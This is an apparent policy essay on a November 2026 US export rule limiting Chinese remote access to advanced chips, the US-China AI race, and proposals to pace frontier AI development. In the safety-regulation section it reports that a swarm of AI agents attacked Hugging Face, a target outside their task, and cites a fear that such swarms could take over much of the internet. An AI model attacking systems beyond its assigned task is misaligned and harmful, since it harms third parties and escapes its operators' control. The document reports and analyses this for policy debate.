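BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and it also covers Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes.

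The limit applies to the total across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that pool their work, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It also covers indirect access, for which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. A data centre that already has its chips also needs permission if it starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer.

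Before shipping to a data centre, suppliers must now obtain its records of how it screens its clients, including who owns or controls them indirectly. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. A seller therefore could not simply ship to a company like Megaspeed while its ownership remained unclear.

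A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

Data centres that were already renting computing power above the limit to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS guidance issued on 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS will decide case by case but has not said what it will consider. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule also does not specify what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence by the deadline.

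The amount of rented compute the rule will stop depends on those decisions and on two gaps. One is an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for users. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a short-video company that is probably ByteDance. ByteDance runs a recommender system, but the same chips could train a language model, so BIS would have to check how they were being used. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception by saying that these operators also need a licence after 90 days.

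The other gap concerns chips located in the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip in Virginia has never left the country, so the rule as written does not stop a Chinese company from renting it. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

The rule may also face a court challenge. A lawyer at Baker McKenzie called it "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department cannot regulate remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (2026). BIS, the department's export control agency, can answer that it is regulating the chips and what their owners do with them, not the rental service. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority, but WilmerHale notes that the bill has not become law.

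### What fits under the limit

National Law Review has worked out how much hardware it takes to exceed 12 million TPP:

| Hardware | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 chips |
| B200 | 334 chips |
| B300 | 223 chips |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 4 racks |

A company just under the limit would have 757 H100s. At 40% of their peak, these perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Dividing the earlier estimates of pretraining compute by this number gives the time each model would take:

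| Model | Pretraining operations | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Kimi K3 | About 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |

A Chinese company that stays under the rule's limit could therefore still rent enough computing power to repeat the training run that made DeepSeek famous, but not enough to train a competitive flagship model in 2026. Switching to Blackwells wouldn't help much, because the limit applies to total computing power rather than the number of chips. DePue estimated that Moonshot used 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for Kimi K3, six to nine times the number the rule allows without a licence. The limit also restricts serving models to users, since a few hundred chips can't handle the demand for a popular one.

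ChinaTalk has modelled how long the rule might delay China. It counts the chips that Chinese companies own or rent in clusters of more than 2,000, then estimates how much later this total would reach a given level under the rule. Every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping a bit more than half of rented compute. ChinaTalk says the share stopped is the model's largest unknown, and it depends on licences, exceptions and smuggling.

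This delay is in compute, which is a poor guide to capability when measured as a total, so losing six months' worth of chips need not add six months to the capability gap. ChinaTalk has long called for a rule like this one, but the model's result depends so heavily on enforcement that a sceptic could use it to argue that the rule will achieve very little.

### The first weeks

On 26 November Reuters reported delays at two leading Chinese developers. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not, according to two unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One of them partly blamed better American defences against distillation. The same person said Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

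The rule is very unlikely to have made GLM-5.5 miss its November date, because it took effect only on 19 November and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to get a licence. Defences against distillation are a more plausible cause, since Anthropic announced its stronger ones in October. But GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion weights, about four times as many as GLM-5, and training a model that much bigger often takes longer than planned. Z.AI is a listed company, and its investors may find American restrictions a more acceptable excuse than engineering problems. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

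Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers, according to a person familiar with its operations. It has released a major model about every six months and expects the gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 could then be delayed until around mid-2027. The person said China doesn't have enough capacity to replace what Moonshot would lose. These delays are a worst case, because BIS may grant some licences.

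Boursorama's *EN EXCLUSIVITÉ-Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques* (2026), a French version of the Reuters report, cites a second source who said Moonshot was trying harder to rent compute in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe would avoid the licence for the five countries but not the 12 million TPP limit, which applies worldwide. The source also said that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to get. If the source is right, the defences at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed Moonshot down but mainly changed which models it distilled.

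The report also says Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre. At the late-November price of $7.19 per hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, roughly the cluster DePue thinks Moonshot needed for Kimi K3. Losing such a deal could plausibly delay a flagship model.

If Moonshot's prediction is right, the effect on the national gap depends on its rivals, because a better model from any Chinese developer would narrow the gap again. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two kinds of restriction to work at different speeds. He says distillation defences affect the later stages of training, and therefore the next update, while limits on rented compute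 affect the long pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Data-centre owners and lenders reacted faster than AI developers. Ronit Jain, whose start-up is building an exchange for compute, says Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to Americans. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), he says the price of a B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. Jain profits from attention to this market, and prices had already been falling in October. They were still more than 50% higher than a year earlier, so the spare chips should find buyers.

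The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* reports that several bankers told Bloomberg they had paused or declined deals with Chinese tenants. The bank Natixis estimates that Chinese companies own or rent 32% of the data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, or as much as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Natixis also cites a calculation that a B200 cluster built mostly with borrowed money must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). An operator that loses one large Chinese tenant can quickly fall below that level. Lenders may therefore restrict Chinese access before BIS rejects any applications.

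Some suppliers had acted earlier. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. The same month, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. BIS says its 2023 rule already set a similar limit, requiring a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute.

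### Penalties and bills

The government has also threatened to punish companies and countries that help China get around the controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. A listing can hurt a company that rents data-centre space abroad. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that after the department listed Megaspeed and six related companies in November, Malaysia's trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

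Being put on the Entity List has less effect on a developer in Beijing. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 but still produced GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026. US rules already barred the best chips from every company with headquarters in China, so the listing added little. Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek for distillation would probably affect their chip supply just as little.

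Treasury sanctions would be more severe, because they can freeze assets and forbid Americans to do business with the company. They could stop American cloud companies from paying a Chinese developer to host its models, for example, but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill that would direct the government to identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models and to punish them, including with sanctions. The agencies' September advisory named six companies but imposed no penalties.

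The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in May 2025, is aimed at smuggling. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and sellers to report signs of diversion. One way to verify location is to time a chip's reply to a coded message from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This would help to find a chip that had been moved from Johor to Shanghai, but it would not detect an unlicensed rental, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

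Chip tracking was still among the proposals before the Senate in mid-November, along with bills to let Congress review chip licences and to make allies match US controls, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. China's internet regulator had already cited American calls for chip tracking in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged security risks of the H20.

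### The argument that controls backfire

Critics believe the controls harm the United States more than China in the long run. Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster while costing Nvidia much of a huge market. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more general argument in Beijing a month later, saying that the more a country restricts others, "the more it incentivises others to find alternative solutions and sources" (Hindustan Times, *South-East Asia makes an AI power grab*). Huawei was by then offering its Ascend chips in South-East Asia and the Middle East. Critics also argue that buyers who can't get chips legally will turn to smugglers, whom no regulator can supervise. Huang and Wong both have something to lose from the controls, since Nvidia wants to sell to China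 and Singapore trades with both sides, but the arguments should still be judged on their merits.

The first is partly right. The controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips, and those customers are now finding the faults in its software. But Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry years before October 2022, and it blocked most imports of Nvidia's H200 even after a January 2026 US rule allowed their export. CNAS (2026) calculated that the rule's cap would permit up to 850,000 of the chips, and Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, according to IFP. Chinese companies evidently wanted the American chips, so it is hard to blame Huawei's protected market on Washington alone. Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology also can't work if their government won't let them buy it.

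Huawei has made progress, though mostly by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system beats an Nvidia GB200 rack on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*, but it uses 384 processors to the rack's 72. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* puts the Huawei 910C's performance at 60% of an H100's. The same article predicts that Huawei won't have a chip close to the H200, which Nvidia released in 2024, until the end of 2027. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, an average of CNAS's figures. At that rate, Huawei would need about three years to replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent.

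While AI chips are scarce, the restrictions cost American companies less than the value of the Chinese sales they lose. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, partly because it had designed the chip for China and had few other customers for it. The H200, however, uses the same kind of memory as the B200, which Nvidia sells elsewhere. IFP calculates that if memory makers can't increase their output, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times as much processing power as those H200s. IFP opposes these sales, and its estimate uses the assumption most favorable to its argument. Still, high rental prices for AI chips suggest that Nvidia could sell most of its chips to other customers. If supply catches up with demand, losing Chinese sales will cost Nvidia more.

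The rental rule will probably push some buyers to smugglers, since it removes the legal alternative that made smuggling unattractive to the leading developers. But smugglers would struggle to replace the computing power that developers rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, a little over half of the rented total. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which were among the smugglers' main sources, so it should make smuggled chips harder to get as demand for them rises. A sharp rise in grey-market prices would be a sign of this.

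The two sides also disagree about how far ahead to look. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term but thinks China could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions as its developers learn to use domestic chips. The case for the rule is therefore stronger if the next two or three years of AI progress will be decisive than if the competition will be long. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. So far, the strongest evidence that they can is Meituan's unaudited account of LongCat-2.0.

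## How the competition is used in arguments over safety regulation

Opponents of binding AI safety rules say China is too close behind for the United States to adopt them. Many supporters of such rules also cite the rivalry, calling for tighter chip controls and better security, which they think would give American developers time to be careful. A third group considers talk of a race dangerous in itself. Whether a rule would eliminate the American lead depends largely on how long it delays American developers. Chinese models usually lag by six or seven months. Most rules now under discussion would cause a shorter delay than that, but a slowdown of a year or more could eliminate the lead.

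### The case against rules

In the strongest form of their case, opponents of safety regulation argue that testing, audits and limits on training slow American companies down because they take time and staff. Chinese companies don't have to follow American law, and opponents say Beijing has little reason to hold them back when they could take the lead. They expect the leading country to sell its AI to the rest of the world, set the technical standards and have the stronger military. A well-meant American rule could therefore, in their view, leave the most powerful models in the hands of a one-party state that never adopted it. If AI also speeds up AI research, even a short delay could be hard to make up, because the country in front might pull further ahead every month.

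The Trump administration adopted this reasoning in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *Winning the Race* said that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards, and that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The plan recommended research into how models work and government tests of frontier models for national security risks, but it did not require developers to take part.

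Opponents of state AI laws made the same case. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to one. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that American companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. People who want a single national law also argue that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China. But Congress had not passed a national safety law to replace the state ones.

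Companies have used the rivalry for several purposes. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide", and asked for relief from state laws. It also cited China when it asked for freedom to train on copyrighted works, a request unrelated to safety. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous" for the race with China. In 2023 he had proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. By September 2026 he had moved partly back toward his earlier position, saying that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

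Investors have been more consistent. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI start-ups, wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. The firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigns against rules it thinks would help China. Investors and developers would save money if such rules were not adopted.

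When Amodei and others called for slower AI development in September 2026, Trump argued against it by appealing to the competition. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that later that month he promised the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and estimated its lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Some commentators agreed with him, including Leavy (2026), who praised his instincts on the subject in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

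Trump's figure of an 18-month lead weakens his conclusion, because a country that far ahead can spend a few months on testing and still be ahead. His argument would be stronger if the lead were shorter, as the model tests suggest.

Trump's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with the argument that a month of safety testing could lose the race. Anyone who believes that should worry much more about chip sales to China. In January 2026 his administration opened the way for sales of H200s there, potentially hundreds of thousands. In November he suggested that Nvidia might be able to sell Blackwells to China in two or three years, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

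The claim that the leader sets the world's terms is also weaker than it sounds. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. A country can also have the best model without having the most users. Many companies abroad already use Chinese models that are months behind, because they are cheap and anyone can download them.

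### The case for rules that starts from the same rivalry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

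- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety research.

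Anthropic's CEO responds to the objection that safety regulation would help China catch up by arguing that the US should protect its lead while American developers give up some of it for safety. He wants the government to stop sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He believes these measures, if done well, would widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

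On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It called for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and a link between the pace of progress and the state of safeguards. Under the last of these, the government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outrun its protections, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He wrote that combining domestic rules with export controls would give "the best of both worlds", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

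A law would also ease the competition among American developers, which is closer than their competition with China. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, while their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that slows down alone could fall behind an American rival long before a Chinese developer overtook it, but a law that slowed all the American developers equally would give none of them an advantage over the others.

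Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies want something similar. They signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Such tools would let a company show its rivals that it was keeping a promise to slow down. The letter is evidence that executives aren't the only ones worried, though the signatories' companies would all have to accept the same limits.

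Security rules should appeal both to supporters of safety regulation and to people who oppose it because of China, since a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model. Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. A law that set a minimum level of protection for all developers would slow American ones a little and make theft by China harder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't set such a minimum.

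Supporters of safety rules also argue that copied models may lose their safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can pass on a model's abilities while weakening its restrictions. This is plausible because a developer collecting examples of Claude's successful work would have little reason to collect its refusals. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models complied with far more harmful requests than American ones, but GLM-5.2 did better, and neither result shows that distillation was the cause. American rules also have limited reach. If an open-weight Chinese model gains a dangerous ability six months after an American one, strict American rules protect the public from that ability only for those six months, unless defenders use the time to prepare.

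Anthropic would gain from the chip controls that Amodei recommends. It doesn't sell Claude in China, so it loses no customers there because of them. The controls hold back developers that undercut its prices, and they may leave more chips for Anthropic and its suppliers to buy. In an earlier essay on how the contest might look in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and mainly needed to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so investors now have a direct interest in this advice too. But most of Amodei's domestic proposals would also restrict Anthropic, which has already delayed its own model.

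The proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). One start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker objected that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, and that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who could block a model. Others thought the plan too weak. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

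Congress may become more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Chip controls already had bipartisan support. They are easier to agree on than safety rules because their costs fall mainly on Nvidia and on foreigners, whereas safety rules would bind most of the industry. Congress could therefore pass the half of Amodei's plan that protects the US lead and leave out the half that would use that lead for safety.

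### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans had built a story of a race to superintelligence with little evidence that China's leaders were taking part. He and Stephen Cave had already warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Such talk can also be self-fulfilling. If American officials announce that whoever wins AI will dominate the world, Chinese officials have a good reason to start racing, and Americans can then cite the response as proof that they were right.

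China's published plans for AI are ambitious, but most concern its use across the economy. In 2017 the government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan sets no target for building superintelligence. In a 2025 assessment quoted by Just Security, US intelligence agencies concluded that China wanted to replace the United States as the world's "most influential AI power" by 2030. This contradicts Ó hÉigeartaigh less than it might seem to, because a country can pursue influence by selling cheap, useful models.

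Chinese developers talk about their goals more like American ones. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named the same goal in February 2025 and added superintelligence that September. Both men may exaggerate to attract investors and talented engineers, as American executives may.

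Public evidence points to a race between companies and a contest between governments for influence. It doesn't show a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, although a government would probably keep such a project secret. The competition between companies matters more for safety rules, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier without any announced state project of this kind.

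Chinese commentators have an interest in the claim that only Americans are racing. Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst quoted by Sputnik from the state-run Global Times, called Amodei's position contradictory because he wants to cooperate with China on safety while trying to widen the American lead. The two aims may be compatible, since the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. But Xiang's complaint shows how the Chinese government could present an offer to slow down together as an attempt to keep China behind.

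### What China regulates

China already regulates chatbots, so the claim that it will not regulate AI is wrong about them, though mostly right about catastrophic risks. Its binding national rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, when the United States had none, and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must respect "core socialist values" and use lawful training data. If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must also pass a security assessment and register it with the authorities. By the end of March 2025 the internet regulator had registered 346 services.

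A February 2024 technical standard for the testing lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. Under the standard, developers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of those it is supposed to refuse. It should also answer nearly all of a second set of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

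Later rules deal with particular harms:

| Rules | In force since | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Political and other unlawful content, training data, security assessments, registration |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden data marking AI-generated text, images, sound and video |
| Human-like services | July 2026 | Chatbots that act as companions or imitate human personalities |

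The December 2025 draft of the rules on human-like services required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have staff take over if a user threatened suicide. These safety rules are stricter than those in most American states, but they address the harm a chatbot might do to its user. They would not catch a model that helped its user harm thousands of other people.

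None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The 2023 rules also exempt research and services that the Chinese public cannot use. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. The rules don't clearly cover publishing its weights for foreigners.

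Chinese officials know about these dangers. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it isn't binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better risk monitoring in general terms.

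American rules have the opposite emphasis. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they don't need approval to release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that these laws mostly require the biggest companies to disclose information, such as the document setting out what their models may and may not do. These duties would hardly slow a company that spends billions of dollars on training.

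Beijing has also delayed its own developers when it thought something else mattered more. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the rules had taken effect and the government had approved the first group of chatbots. In the meantime, ChatGPT was spreading around the world. More recently, the government decided to block imports of the H200. China's leaders have not held developers back to reduce catastrophic risks, but these cases make it hard to claim that they would never slow their developers down.

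### Comparing the delay with the lead

A month of required testing before release would take up about a seventh of a seven-month lead. Testing every model would not necessarily increase the loss, because the developer can work on the next model while evaluators test the last one. The tenth American model, like the first, would reach the public one month later than it otherwise would.

A waiting period before a new model can be used to help build its successor has a larger effect, because each delay also holds up the next step. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out one of 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. With the longer wait, AI would take over all AI research about two months later than otherwise,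 and nearly all office work 3.5 to five months later. With the 14-day wait, the delays would be two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement to an AI model.

The last column of this table shows what would remain of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down at all:

| Proposal | Delay to American progress | Lead remaining |
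|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Very little | About 7 months |
| 14-day wait | 2 to 4 weeks | About 6 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 to 5 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Amodei's "extra year" | 12 months | None, with China 5 months ahead |
| Two extra years | 24 months | None, with China 17 months ahead |

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of a pretraining run "very substantial", but Lifland estimates from his model that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement may still be worthwhile to keep the model's weights secure.

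The table is too pessimistic about the longer slowdowns, because Chinese developers would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. Chinese developers distil American models, copy methods that American developers have already shown to work, and buy training material more cheaply a few months later. They lose that help if American developers produce nothing new for them to copy.

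ChinaTalk uses an estimate by IFP to work out how long the United States could stop AI progress before losing its lead. IFP calculates that the leading American developers' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of it. If this is right, and American progress stopped completely, Chinese developers would approach today's American level after about seven months, then need roughly another six to pass it with their own compute. The United States could therefore stop for about 13 months, rather than seven, before losing the lead. ChinaTalk would add about two months for models that American companies have built but not released.

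By this calculation, one extra year is barely possible and would leave almost no lead, far from the large lead Amodei wants. Two extra years are not possible. The estimate for distillation also relies on thin evidence, mainly small experiments such as DeepSeek's with R1. If Chinese developers have gained less from American models than IFP thinks, the United States has less time.

Tighter chip controls would help less than their supporters may hope, at least in the short run. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth just over three months. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Cutting off all of them would multiply the American advantage by 1.5, which adds about two months. The controls could add more over several years if they kept China's supply from growing,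 but a slowdown that began in 2027 could not use that extra time before it had been gained.

By the same rule, limits on American compute would slow development less than one might expect. American developers could give up half their compute for training and research and lose about three months, assuming that capability keeps rising steadily with each doubling of compute, as it has in the past.

Delaying only the release of models is the option that would least reduce the American lead. If American companies held each model back for six more months but continued their research, they would keep their real lead, and Chinese developers would wait six months longer for new models to learn from. But such a delay does little to prevent accidents inside the companies, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a test.

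The United States could adopt rules on disclosure, testing, security and outside evaluators, along with a waiting period of up to 90 days, without China's agreement, because all of these fit within the present American lead. A slowdown of about a year would require effective action against distillation and theft, and some luck. Anything much longer would require China to slow down as well. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small, so he wants the United States to pause AI research soon and try hard to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed, he would want the country to resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Casar's permanent ban has the same problem as a long pause, because an American law would not stop Chinese developers from building what it outlawed.

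### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrow promise, and neither government had a plausible reason to want AI to control those decisions.

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups. Trump made clear that he would share little, saying he would "rather not integrate" because the United States was so far ahead. Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his November essay.

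An incident channel is worth having even between rivals. If a swarm of AI agents running on American servers attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing could ask whether the attack was deliberate before responding. The channel doesn't require either side to slow down or to reveal how its models work, which is probably why the governments could agree on it.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks from AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump proposed wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, and the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations, according to 24 Chasa. The published accounts describe general statements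 on AI but no new commitments. It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for that month has taken place.

At the summit, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Xi has wanted a larger role for international bodies since at least 2025, when he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules and make AI a "public good", as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, which would also increase China's influence.

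The new restrictions on renting chips took effect on the day of the meeting. HeadTopics reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official account, although China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

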